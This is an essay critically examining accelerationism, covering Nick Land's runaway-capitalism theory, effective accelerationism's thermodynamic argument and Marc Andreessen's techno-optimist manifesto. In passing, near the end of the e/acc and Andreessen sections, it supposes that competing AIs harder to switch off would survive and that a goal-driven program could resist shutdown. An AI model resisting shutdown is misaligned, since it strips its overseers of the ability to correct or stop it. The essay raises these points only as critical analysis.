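# Accelerationist visions of the singularity, from Nick Land to effective accelerationism

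## Nick Land's theory of capitalism as a runaway machine intelligence

Accelerationists hold that people should speed up the joint growth of capitalism and technology, or at least leave it unchecked. The English philosopher Nick Land, who did most to shape the idea, expects that growth to end in a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that people can no longer foresee or direct what follows. The statistician I. J. Good gave the usual argument for such a point in 1965. He argued that a machine better than every human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build a better one still. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay.

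Good's argument depends on positive feedback, a loop in which a change causes more change in the same direction. When a microphone is too near its loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, and the microphone picks up the louder hum, until it becomes a howl. A thermostat uses negative feedback, which counteracts change. When the room gets too warm, the thermostat cuts the heating and the temperature comes back down.

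Land connected this engineering idea to a political question. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari used the term "deterritorialization" for the way capitalism dissolves fixed customs, borders and roles. They asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push further into it and "accelerate the process", a phrase they credited to Nietzsche. Land, born in 1962, taught at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998 and argued for pushing further into the market. At Warwick in 1995, he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a small group that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction, jungle music and the occult.

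Benjamin Noys, an opponent of accelerationism, used the word as a criticism in 2008 and defined it in a 2010 book. A case study for REF 2021, the British audit of university research, also dates the first definition to 2010. Left accelerationists want to take over capitalism's technology and leave capitalism behind. Right accelerationists, Land above all, want more capitalism, and "unconditional" accelerationists think the process continues regardless of anyone's politics. Neo-Nazis, including the man who murdered 51 people in Christchurch in 2019, use the word for terrorism meant to start a race war. *The No-Human Future* (Vincent Lê, 2026) rightly treats that as a separate ideology.

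### How the loop runs

Land stated the theory most plainly in a late essay, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). He writes that commerce and industry "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". Land gives no example, but a cotton mill can illustrate the process. A large market for cloth makes a power loom worth its price. The loom produces more cloth than the existing market can take, so the owner ships it further, and the wider market pays for more looms. Nothing in this sequence returns output to its starting level. Land calls the pure form of this process "uncompensated capitalism" and acknowledges that real economies fit it only to a degree.

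Land then argues that the loop depends less on outside inputs as it tightens. Machines make other machines, and past profits supply new capital. He describes this as "ever greater autonomy, or automation", treating the two words as interchangeable. He calls the loop nihilistic because it serves no purpose beyond its own growth, and he concludes that mankind is its "temporary host, not its master".

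Land says little in the 2017 essay about why such a loop should produce intelligence and not just more cloth. He gives his reasons in the older texts of *Fanged Noumena* (2011), a collection of his writings from 1987 to 2007.

Land considers capitalism intelligent partly because of the price system. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), he describes markets as the "immanent intelligence" of the economy's infrastructure. Prices combine what scattered buyers and sellers know and guide production without anyone in charge. Friedrich Hayek had made much the same point about prices, but Land also treats the market as an early artificial intelligence that computers will extend.

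The other reason is wages. Land argues in "Meltdown" (1994) that under capitalism, technology replaces human activity that firms count as a wage cost. This gives firms a motive to replace people in mental as well as manual work. In "Circuitries" (1992), he had already listed the functions of the cerebral cortex among the last that machines would take over. "Human brains are to thinking what mediaeval villages were to engineering," he wrote, meaning that thought would outgrow them.

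The wage argument is the most solid part of the theory. It uses ordinary economics to explain why firms with no hostility to humanity would pay for machines that think. It doesn't show that the machines will act for themselves, or that the economy as a whole will become a single agent with humans as its host. Land relies on an analogy from biology for those claims.

### An invasion from the future

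The analogy comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In his account, organic molecules developed on the crystals and at first depended on them, but gradually took over the copying until life no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought a second takeover of this kind was under way, with machines replacing people as the organic molecules had replaced the clay.

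In "Machinic Desire", Land identifies this takeover with capitalism. He writes that what people experience as the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space" that must build itself entirely from the resources of its enemy, humanity, including human desires. Land denies that greed is a private vice. He takes a capitalist's striving to turn ten billion dollars into twenty as a sign that the loop is driving him, since he has no personal use for the money.

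The clay analogy is a vivid and at least coherent picture of how a host might become dispensable. But the clay could drop out only because the organic molecules could already copy themselves without it, whereas companies in Land's economy still sell to human customers and pay human owners. Land answers that ownership spread over millions of anonymous shareholders has become as nominal as democratic sovereignty. That may be an accurate account of who controls a large company, but it doesn't explain what the company would produce, or for whom, if the people were gone.

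The phrase about the future is harder to take literally. Land and the CCRU later named part of what he had in mind "hyperstition", an idea that helps to make itself real. Land describes it as a positive feedback circuit with culture as one of its components. For example, if investors come to expect thinking machines, they pay for laboratories and data centres, the laboratories produce better systems, and the better systems attract more investors. The expectation has then helped to cause the future it describes, though every cause still comes before its effect.

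Land claims more than this sober version. The CCRU's definition of hyperstition included a fictional quantity that works as a "time-traveling device". When the journalist Monica Sobchak suggested in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (2025) that the spirits in CCRU writing must be allegories, he replied, "They're not metaphors," and accepted "time-traveling AIs from the future" as roughly the idea. He offers no evidence that the future can cause past events, and the argument about capitalism doesn't depend on that claim. Hyperstition in the sober sense does happen, as bank runs show, but its power is limited because a badly designed machine won't work however much money belief raises for it.

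### Does the loop reach a singularity?

In "Meltdown", Land commits himself to a prediction of how the process ends: "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He delivered the text at a Warwick conference in May 1994, a year before the CCRU existed, and the group printed it in 1997. Written in the clipped style of a cyberpunk novel, it opens with the Earth already captured by a "technocapital singularity", which began when Renaissance calculation and ocean navigation met a growing trade in commodities. Social order crumbles as the feedback between technology and trade speeds up. Then, "as markets learn to manufacture intelligence", governments try to regain control and fail. Land uses the term Human Security System for everything humans have built to protect themselves, from the family to the state.

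Positive feedback alone doesn't get him there. Take some quantity x, which might stand for the size of the technological economy, and let it start at 1. If x grows at the rate kx, each unit of it adds the same amount per unit of time however large the total becomes, and x follows the exponential curve e^(kt). If x grows at the rate kx², each unit adds more as the total rises, and x follows 1/(1 − kt). Both are positive feedback. With k = 0.1 they part company like this:

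| Time | Growth at kx | Growth at kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. It eventually becomes enormous, but it never reaches infinity. Only growth that reaches infinity at a finite date has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Going by the 2017 essay, Land's loop resembles exponential growth. If commerce and industry each grow at a rate proportional to the other, both grow exponentially and no faster. To produce a singularity, each would have to grow at a rate proportional to the product of the two, and Land gives no reason why they would.

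"Meltdown" suggests the opposite. Land lists a series of thresholds: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. Each gap is half the one before, from 256 years down to 1, so the dates converge on 2012. If some quantity doubled at each threshold, it would follow the curve in the right-hand column, where x doubles at time 5, again at 7.5 and again at 8.75. (Land calls his curve "logistic", but a logistic curve levels off.) He doesn't identify the quantity, however, or explain what happened in 1756 or 1884 to make them thresholds. He seems to have picked an end point and halved the gaps to get the dates, and 2012 passed without a meltdown. We can excuse the list as fiction, but then it isn't evidence that the process speeds up in this way.

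Land comes closest to giving a reason in "Circuitries", where he complains that engineers confuse two sorts of runaway. Short-range runaway soon burns out. The philosopher Kenneth Sayre had this sort in mind when he warned that unchecked positive feedback destroys the system it occurs in. Long-range runaway, according to Land, survives because it redesigns itself as it goes. Such a loop might well raise its own rate of growth, as the mathematics requires, and Good had argued something similar about machines that design machines. But Land's examples are Nietzsche's will to power, Freud's death drive and the "dissipative structures" of the chemist Ilya Prigogine, which are patterns that last as long as energy flows through them. The rolling cells in a heated liquid are one such pattern, and they keep their shape rather than growing towards infinity.

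Land also plays down an idea from his French source, Deleuze and Guattari. They thought that capitalism sets up new boundaries as it breaks down old ones, a counter-movement they called reterritorialization. Land classes this among retardations and partial compensations, as though it were friction on the real process. If it is instead part of how capitalism works, then the feedback loop has a built-in regulator, and how the two forces balance is a question for economic history rather than definition.

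Land makes a more modest claim at the start of the 2017 essay, and it survives. He argues that thinking takes time and that the time available for collective decisions is shrinking, so a public debate about acceleration will begin "just in time to be too late". This requires only that change outpace parliaments and courts, not that it reach infinity. Such change would leave people unable to direct events, which meets most of the ordinary definition of a technological singularity. It would not show that events were heading towards a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), let alone towards human extinction.

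### Whatever accelerates is capital

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams attacked the theory from the left in their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" (2013). They agreed with Land that the technology capitalism has developed could transform the world, but they thought he had mistaken speed for acceleration. They argued that capitalism moves fast within fixed limits, because it has to turn a profit, and that it holds back or wastes unprofitable inventions. They thought a society that planned its technology for other ends could go further.

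In the 2017 essay, Land replies that left accelerationists rely on a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. He defines capital as nothing other than "the abstract accelerative social factor". He concludes that whatever can keep acceleration going will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital", and that a clearly left-wing accelerationism is therefore impossible.

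If anything that accelerates counts as capital, Land wins the argument by definition. If a planned economy overtook market economies in building intelligent machines, Srnicek and Williams would count that as evidence for their view, but Land could reply that the planners were capital after all. Sobchak quotes Land calling China's mixture of communism and capitalism the greatest engine of social and economic development "the world has ever known". The Chinese state owns banks and directs investment on a vast scale. If all of that is capital because it accelerates, the word no longer distinguishes markets from planning, and the theory gives no reason to prefer markets.

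Land's 2017 appeal to an essence also fits poorly with his earlier view in "Machinic Desire", where he wrote that "Capital is not an essence but a tendency." He could reconcile the two texts by saying that the essence he means in 2017 is the tendency, but one can measure a tendency and find that it is weak.

One version of the claim can be tested against history. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* attributes to Land the view that capitalism has consumed every attempt to direct the process beyond it, especially attempts from the left. A single successful attempt would refute this. Land thinks history supports him, and wrote that by 2017 left accelerationism had turned back into ordinary socialism. Noys (2025), who has no sympathy for Land, also finds in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that the movement's passions have faded, above all on the left. But the failure of a small intellectual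 movement is very weak evidence about what economies can do.

Reza Negarestani, a philosopher whom Land influenced and who has since turned against him, is less patient with this move. He writes in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) that a position which "immunizes itself against reasons" doesn't deserve politeness. This charge is fair to the definition of capital but less fair to the argument about wages, which gives reasons and could be wrong.

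### From the Dark Enlightenment to San Francisco

Land had a breakdown after leaving Warwick, moved to Shanghai, and reappeared on the political right. In "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012), a series of online essays, he drew on Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger who wants a chief executive to run each state like a company. Land argues that politicians who must win the next election spend on present consumption what society could have invested, so democratic and egalitarian policies delay the singularity. He wants to remove democracy, which works as a thermostat in the terms of the 2017 essay.

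But if the loop is as autonomous as Land claims, it is unclear why it should matter who governs. "Meltdown" had treated governments as already beaten. The philosopher Ray Brassier, who co-edited *Fanged Noumena*, complained in 2017 that Land had gone from declaring politics dead to holding standard reactionary opinions. The best defence of Land is that politics changes only the speed of the process, so a democracy can delay the outcome but not prevent it. However, Land hasn't shown that a democracy couldn't delay it indefinitely.

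Land keeps some distance from his early work, which he has described as belonging to "another life" (quoted in Clarice Pelotas Rios, *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, 2025). Rios thinks the main change is in Land's picture of what arrives from the future. By October 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen was listing Land as a "patron saint". In an interview with Sobchak for The Spectator that month, Land said that he liked liberalism and feared that mass immigration would undo it. He was gloomier about acceleration than in the 1990s, calling it "a kind of entropy with speed attached", and said that "you can't command the process, but you can move with it". He took it as a sign of the times that even cautious people now spoke of artificial general intelligence arriving by about 2027.

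The New Yorker reported on Land's appearance in San Francisco in 2026. He first met Yarvin in person there in February, more than a decade after adopting Yarvin's political ideas.

Lê thinks that through all these changes Land has wanted to break the human habit of seeing reality as arranged around ourselves. On Lê's reading, Land looked to revolution against capitalism to do this around 1988, but by 1993 he looked to capitalism itself, because a coming superintelligence would expose our own minds as one limited kind among others. Maya Kronic, a former member of the CCRU, disagrees about the early years and holds that Land was never on the left.

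Lê's account explains why Land can describe human extinction without alarm, and suggests that the economics may matter less to him than it seems to. In an earlier article, Lê compares him with Brassier, who kept Land's idea that death refutes our self-importance but based it on cosmology, since the solar system will eventually perish whatever our politics. Brassier reaches the philosophical conclusion without a theory of capitalism, a superintelligence or a date. If Land's aim was to humble us, the death of the sun would have been enough, and the runaway loop has to be justified as a claim about economics and machines.

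## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics

Land used economics and an analogy with biology to argue that capitalism would end in machine intelligence. In 2022, a few pseudonymous Twitter users tried to reach a similar conclusion from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. They called their movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc.

One of the founders, who went by Beff Jezos, announced effective accelerationism in May 2022. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, describes the first replies as a mix of praise, criticism and puzzlement. The name mocks effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have put much of their effort into reducing the dangers of AI. In a discussion that diyhpl.us transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos said the founders had decided to "troll" the altruists a bit.

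On 10 July 2022 Jezos and another founder, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which sets out the theory point by point. Marc Andreessen and other investors later adopted the label. In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing and at Google X. By then Verdon had founded Extropic, a company that designs chips meant to run AI on far less energy. He thinks a civilisation should maximise its total intelligence, so his philosophy roughly aligns with his commercial interests.

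### The argument of the Notes

The founders wrote the Notes quickly, as a list. Put in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Life began through dissipative adaptation, a process in which matter rearranges itself so as to capture energy and preserve or copy its own form.
2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it to more entropy (roughly, energy spread too thinly to do work).
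3. Many copies use up free energy faster than one does. Evolution is therefore a special case of the same principle.
4. Intelligence is another special case, on a shorter timescale, because it helps an organism notice patterns that lead to resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold.
5. Groups of agents, such as firms and states, form "meta-organisms" that compete for resources.
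6. Capitalism moves resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation, which makes it a form of intelligence, as Land had held.
7. Variety and competition find new uses for resources better than central control does, because no central authority can observe or predict enough.
8. People should therefore leave the process free and help it towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity". They needn't insist that intelligence stay biological, since it will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars.

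Effective accelerationism's argument depends mostly on its claim about what the universe favours. Without that claim, it is a fairly familiar case for free markets, with some speculation about minds.

### What the equations bound

Jeremy England, then a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed dissipative adaptation to describe how matter can change while an outside force does work on it. The force pushes a clump of particles over a barrier that random jostling would rarely get it across. If the clump then sheds the energy as heat, it can't easily go back. Over time, the matter should collect in arrangements that it reached by absorbing and shedding a lot of energy. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still presents this as a hypothesis, in which absorbed work may or may not outweigh the other influences on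 the matter's final arrangement.

The mathematics begins with a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, the paper that the Notes cite, write it in this form:

P(backward) / P(forward) = e^(−βΔQ)

P(forward) is the probability that a system, from a given starting state, follows one exact path. P(backward) is the probability that it retraces that path if someone reverses every particle's velocity and runs the outside force backwards. ΔQ is the heat the system gives off on the forward path. β is 1/kT, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to run in reverse, relative to running forwards.

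That doesn't make processes that give off more heat more likely to happen. If someone pushes a light book and then a heavy book off the same shelf, both are practically certain to fall. The heavy one warms the floor more, but the extra heat only lowers P(backward), the probability that the fall undoes itself. It doesn't make the heavy book more likely to fall.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied the same reasoning to things that copy themselves. Let state I be a broth with one *E. coli* bacterium in it, and state II the broth twenty minutes later, with two. England derived this inequality:

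β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ΔS_int + ln π(II→I) ≥ 0

Here ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the average heat given off, ΔS_int is the change in the entropy of the broth and its bacteria, and π(II→I) is the probability that the system returns from two bacteria to one in another twenty minutes. That probability is tiny, so its logarithm is a large negative number, and the heat and entropy terms together must be large enough to offset it. More generally, the inequality sets a minimum for the sum of these two terms when a change is hard to undo.

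England estimated the minimum heat a bacterium must release to replicate, in units of kT for each peptide bond, the link that holds proteins together. Irreversibility accounts for about 75 of these units, and he allowed up to 10 more for putting molecules in order. A real bacterium releases 220, less than three times the minimum. England found it remarkable that the cell wastes so little. In his example, a good replicator dissipates little energy, which is close to the opposite of the lesson e/acc draws.

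He also compared RNA with DNA. A short strand of RNA that copies itself within an hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts much longer before it falls apart, so it would have to release 16, more than the same reaction can supply. The bound therefore rules out a DNA replicator in this case, but it never implies that a replicator will appear.

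Physicists disagree about how much even this establishes. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's starting relation by another route, thought it rested on serious physics, and took it to imply that a replicator that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, rejects the usual reading that the bound relates heat to the rates at which replicators multiply and die, and suggests that no universal relation of that kind can exist.

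The phrase "exponentially favors" has a better source in the paper by Perunov and colleagues, who compare two possible outcomes, II and III, of the same starting state:

ln(odds of II against III) = size + reversal + heat − fluctuation

Each term on the right is a difference between II and III. Size is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that count as an outcome. Reversal is the logarithm of the probability that the system returns from that outcome along the usual paths. Heat is the average amount given off on the way to the outcome, in units of kT, and fluctuation corrects for how much that amount varies. If II gives off 10 units more heat than III and the two outcomes are otherwise equal, the odds favor II by e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, which is the exponential preference. But if the system is also e^10 times less likely to return from II than from III, the heat and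 reversal terms cancel and the odds are even.

Perunov and colleagues admit that anyone who wants the reversal probabilities needs to know every transition the system can make, and might as well run a full simulation. They therefore suppose that, among an astronomical number of possible arrangements, many are equally large and equally easy to reach and differ mainly in the heat term. Within that group, the arrangements that dissipate the most are the most likely. This is a reasonable conjecture about some systems, but it assumes other things are equal, and the Notes omit that condition.

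In 2015, seven years before e/acc existed, England himself warned that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". He added that dissipation need not keep rising. A reader quotes the passage in a comment on the LessWrong post *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*.

That post accepts England's derivation but disputes its application to the universe as a whole. England's systems exchange heat with their surroundings while an outside force does work on them, but as far as anyone knows, no outside force does work on the universe. The post also points out that Mercury takes in and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth but has no life. Black holes hold vastly more entropy than living things produce. A civilisation that used all the starlight in the galaxy would forgo more entropy by preventing a single merger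 of two black holes than it could generate in billions of years.

Another reader replied that one can ask whether the balance tips towards organised structure in smaller regions. It may well do so, and the Earth is a plausible case. But that supports only the claim that driven matter sometimes organises itself. It doesn't mean the cosmos has a direction, and the equations give no reason to expect the organised matter to be a market economy.

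### Variety and what it selects

The Notes support their case for competition with a theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The simplest version assumes a population of several types, each with a fixed growth rate r and a share p of the total. A type's share changes at the rate p(r − m), where m is the population's average growth rate. Multiplying this rate by r and adding up over all the types shows that m rises at a rate equal to the variance in growth rates.

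Take three equally common types that grow at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.0067, so the mean at first rises by 0.0067 per unit of time. If nothing new enters the population, it develops like this:

| Time | Share growing at 0 | Share growing at 0.1 | Share growing at 0.2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.100 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 0.158 | 0.0042 |
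| 50 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0.199 | 0.0001 |

Under the theorem, the types that multiply fastest make up a growing share of the total, whatever the reason for their growth. If the types are firms, and the third grows fastest because it saves money by dumping waste in a river, the mean still rises.

The table also shows that competition uses up variety. The Notes treat "keep variety" and "let the market decide" as the same advice, but a market where one firm wins everything has little variety left, and a government that breaks up the winner may restore some. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer markets to planners, since plant breeders select from varied stock towards a goal of their own. Verdon himself cites crop companies that do this.

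The Notes have a better argument against central control, which doesn't depend on Fisher. Information decays as it passes up a hierarchy, those at the top work with crude models, and anyone who corrupts the top controls everything below. These problems weaken the case for detailed commands much more than the case for broad rules, since a government can set a speed limit without knowing where each driver is going.

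In mid-2026 Verdon defended variety on the Manifold podcast, in the episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. The host, physicist Steve Hsu, said that people worried about AI would say they welcome variety as long as someone reduces the chance of an outcome disastrous for humans. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because the extremes also produce the great inventions.

He is right that some safety rules keep out good products, but people often accept that trade-off. Drug trials, for example, stop many poisons and still let cures through. His favourite example, the start-ups of San Francisco, works because a company that fails loses its investors' money but doesn't destroy the companies around it. Variety protects a population only as long as one failure doesn't spread to the rest. If one experiment could destroy everyone, running more experiments would increase the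 danger. Fisher's theorem would give no reassurance in that case, because it applies only to a population that still exists.

### Following the "will of the universe"

Even sound physics wouldn't settle what people ought to do. The Notes urge readers to follow the "will of the universe", by which the founders mean its supposed bias towards larger and smarter civilisations. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. A reader commenting on the Notes made the same point by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

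The LessWrong post raises another problem in passing. If the universe's preference were as strong as a law of nature, nobody would need to urge people to follow it, just as someone thrown from an aeroplane doesn't have to decide whether to fall. If people do have a choice, the preference can't be that strong.

Verdon's reply is "accelerate or die". He told Hsu that those who embrace technology will pass on more of their genes and ideas, while those who resist will fade out. This prediction gives people a reason to help only if they want something to last and can make it last by accelerating. A family or a company might be in that position for a while. But Hsu had asked about a person who wants human beings to remain in charge and would accept nothing else. Verdon expects humans who stay as they are to die out whatever happens, so he can't promise this person that accelerating would do much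 to keep humans in charge.

The prediction also depends on what people do. Verdon calls progress inevitable, yet he fears a world government that would ban rival AIs and stifle progress, and he thinks the outcome would have been bad if e/acc had not campaigned against heavy regulation of AI. He replies that people can at least avoid needless suffering on the way. He also expects that an asteroid would eventually destroy a society that stopped developing technology. That may be true, but an impact millions of years away is a weak reason to hurry this decade.

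Verdon now gives a moral theory as well as a prediction. He rejects the view, which he attributes to many effective altruists, that good consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. He argues that pain is just a noisy signal that a creature may not survive, so we should measure survival directly, along with the free energy that a civilisation captures to sustain itself and grow. On this view, the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use, also measures moral progress.

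Verdon's measure wrongly gives an operation the same value with or without anaesthetic if the patient is equally likely to survive, even though every patient would prefer the anaesthetic. Pain may have evolved as a warning, but it doesn't follow that this is the only reason it is bad.

The two halves of the measure, survival and energy capture, also don't always go together. A diamond can last for billions of years while capturing almost no energy, and a forest fire releases a great deal of energy but is out within weeks. Verdon links energy to survival through the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and says he is preparing papers with people from Friston's lab. But the "free energy" in Friston's theory measures how badly an organism's model predicts what it senses, and the theory holds that organisms keep it low. It shares little more than a name and some mathematics with the energy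 that drives an engine, so Verdon still has to show that lowering Friston's free energy means capturing more physical energy.

### Would unconscious machines lose?

A philosophical zombie behaves intelligently but experiences nothing. If such machines replaced humanity, industry might fill the galaxy with nobody there to enjoy it. The Notes dismiss this worry in one sentence, claiming without argument that zombies will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious minds.

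The Notes say elsewhere that consciousness arises automatically once intelligence is great enough. If so, highly intelligent zombies can't exist, with or without competition. If not, selection will favour consciousness only if it does something that unconscious machinery can't do with as little energy. Two machines that do the same work on the same power will multiply at the same rate, even if only one has experiences. The variance in their growth rates is zero, so by Fisher's theorem selection favours neither. If experience uses extra energy, selection favours the zombie.

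Human beings are conscious and have done well, which is some evidence that consciousness is useful, or at least hard to avoid, in a brain made of neurons, but little evidence about a mind made in another way. Viruses and bacteria multiply enormously without anything we would recognise as a mind. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* includes the same worry, that the best replicator might be mindless.

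Verdon's later comments to Hsu make the problem harder. He said that whether machines are conscious is becoming a serious question, but also that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics. If only physical quantities count, a civilisation with no conscious members scores as well as a conscious one that captures the same energy, and his measure gives no reason to care which of them spreads through space.

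### Verdon's position in 2026

Verdon said in the same conversation that Jezos began as a character. He believed that Twitter's ranking rewarded extremes, so he took the position furthest from that of people worried about AI, even if his private views were more nuanced. Some of the bravado in early e/acc may therefore have been tactical. But he hasn't abandoned the theory, and he still calls himself "Landian" in one respect, because he thinks capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm.

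He also uses Land's idea of hyperstition against his opponents. He argues that people who dwell on AI catastrophe steer the world towards it, as when a company trains a model for offensive hacking to study the danger. The example has some merit, but the argument doesn't generalise very far, because worrying about a failure can also help prevent it, as when engineers build safer bridges because they worry about collapse.

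His views on humanity's future sound milder than those in the Notes. He hopes that people and machines will live in symbiosis, and that AI will help people redesign their genes to live longer and become more intelligent. He expects some people to merge with machines and some machines to develop separately, and says he is at peace with all of it.

He thinks opponents of AI wrongly imagine machines as greedy humans. Current systems, he says, start up, do some work from their notes and shut down, with little or no interest in their own survival. He grants that this could change, and his own theory implies that it should, since it holds that every system tries to maximise its persistence and that competition rewards those that succeed. If many AIs compete for computers and customers, the ones that are harder to switch off will tend to survive.

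Verdon now sees even the singularity differently. He compares it to the edge of a black hole, which looks to a distant observer like a place where physics breaks down, while someone falling through notices nothing special. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because whoever crosses that edge can't come back, and a real singularity lies at the centre, which Verdon mentions but sets aside as "a different story".

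He worries most about a large gap in capability, with one company or country so far ahead that it can predict and control everyone else. He wants open-source models and widely owned computers, and suggests a right to computing power modelled on the American right to bear arms. He told Hsu's co-interviewer that he used to favour purely decentralised government but now thinks some balance with central authority is important. He reasons that because little information reaches the top, the top should exert little control, much as the Federal Reserve makes a single choice about interest rates and leaves the rest to companies.

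That leaves room for a few simple rules about AI, and Verdon accepts that there may be some eventually. He wants none until people understand how the technology works. Land's warning that public debate will start too late is a reason to doubt this plan. If AI changes faster than anyone can study it, as Verdon hopes it will, people may never understand it well enough for him to accept any rules.

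## Marc Andreessen's manifesto and the case against slowing AI

Marc Andreessen, already one of e/acc's best-known supporters, took accelerationism into mainstream business and politics. He co-founded Netscape, the company behind an early web browser, and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. According to TIME, the firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, so he stands to gain if governments leave AI unregulated. This financial interest is a reason to check his figures, but his arguments could still be right.

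In June 2023 Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of nearly 7,000 words. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He argued that AI is software that people build, own and control. He called the fear that AI will decide to kill us a category error, because living things evolved to fight for survival and software did not. He also borrowed a story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol while bootleggers profited from the ban. In his version, people who are sincerely worried about AI campaign for rules, and big AI companies profit when those rules keep out smaller rivals.

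Andreessen's point about bootleggers is good, because established companies often gain from rules that only they can afford to follow. His argument about evolution is weaker, because a program with no will to live can still resist a shutdown if the shutdown would stop it from reaching a goal.

Andreessen followed his defence of AI with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023, turning that defence into a general theory of growth. The manifesto is a long series of short statements, many of which begin "We believe". His firm reissued a podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, on 1 January 2026.

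### A machine that never stops

Andreessen starts from growth because he thinks everything good follows from it. An economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. Rich countries are losing population, and natural resources have physical and political limits, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth forever.

In Andreessen's account, markets find and spread useful technologies. Like Land, he treats the market as a form of intelligence, and he uses Hayek's point about prices to argue against central planning. Growth then leads to more growth. Suppose a new machine halves the price of shoes. A family that used to spend $200 a year on them has $100 left for something else. Entrepreneurs hire people and buy machines to supply it, and some of those machines lower the price of another product. Andreessen calls this the "techno-capital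 machine" and expects it to run forever because human wants are endless. Its main inputs are intelligence and energy, which he wants to put in a positive feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity".

Most economists would accept that long-run growth depends mainly on technology. Ruling out people and resources as sources of growth makes technology the best candidate, but it doesn't show that technology has no limits.

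We can calculate a limit to the energy half of the loop. Andreessen wants everyone to reach the energy use of the developed world and then to use a thousand times more. An American uses about 9 kilowatts on average, so 8 billion people living that way would use 72 terawatts, and a thousand times that is 72,000 terawatts. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so the planet would have to shed 60% more heat than it does now. That would require it to be roughly 30°C warmer, whether the power came from coal or from fusion. Andreessen does hope to settle other planets, and industry could move into space, but energy use on Earth can't keep growing forever.

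He also expects the machine to keep people in work. Land thought firms would replace people wherever machines were cheaper. Andreessen answers with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one to free up time for legal work. Andreessen argues that people will likewise always have jobs, however good the machines become.

Ricardo's principle implies that people will have something to trade, but it doesn't determine how much they will earn. If a machine costs $1 an hour to run and does ten times as much as a worker, nobody who can get the machine will pay the worker more than 10 cents an hour. Wages could stay high if such machines were scarce, or if customers preferred a human. Andreessen appeals to 300 years in which machines raised wages, but those machines took over some tasks and left people the rest, so they are not a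 precedent for an AI that could do all of them.

### Who keeps the gains

Andreessen argues that the spiral does not mainly enrich investors. He cites the economist William Nordhaus for the claim that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces, while 98% goes to the rest of society.

He reports the figure accurately. In "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy" (2004), Nordhaus studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Profits should have risen along with productivity if innovators had kept the gains from better technology, but lower prices passed nearly all of those gains on to customers. Nordhaus estimated the innovators' share at about 2.2%.

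That is an average over half a century in which rivals could usually copy a good idea. An AI company with no close rival might keep far more, and one whose rivals give similar models away might keep less. The figure also leaves out harms that don't show up in prices, such as climate change, the subject of the work that won Nordhaus a Nobel prize.

The 2% figure even supports part of the case for regulation. A company that collects a fiftieth of its product's benefits has too little reason to pursue the benefits that go to others, and it has no more reason to prevent harms to strangers. If an AI disaster killed everyone, the company responsible would bear only a tiny part of the loss.

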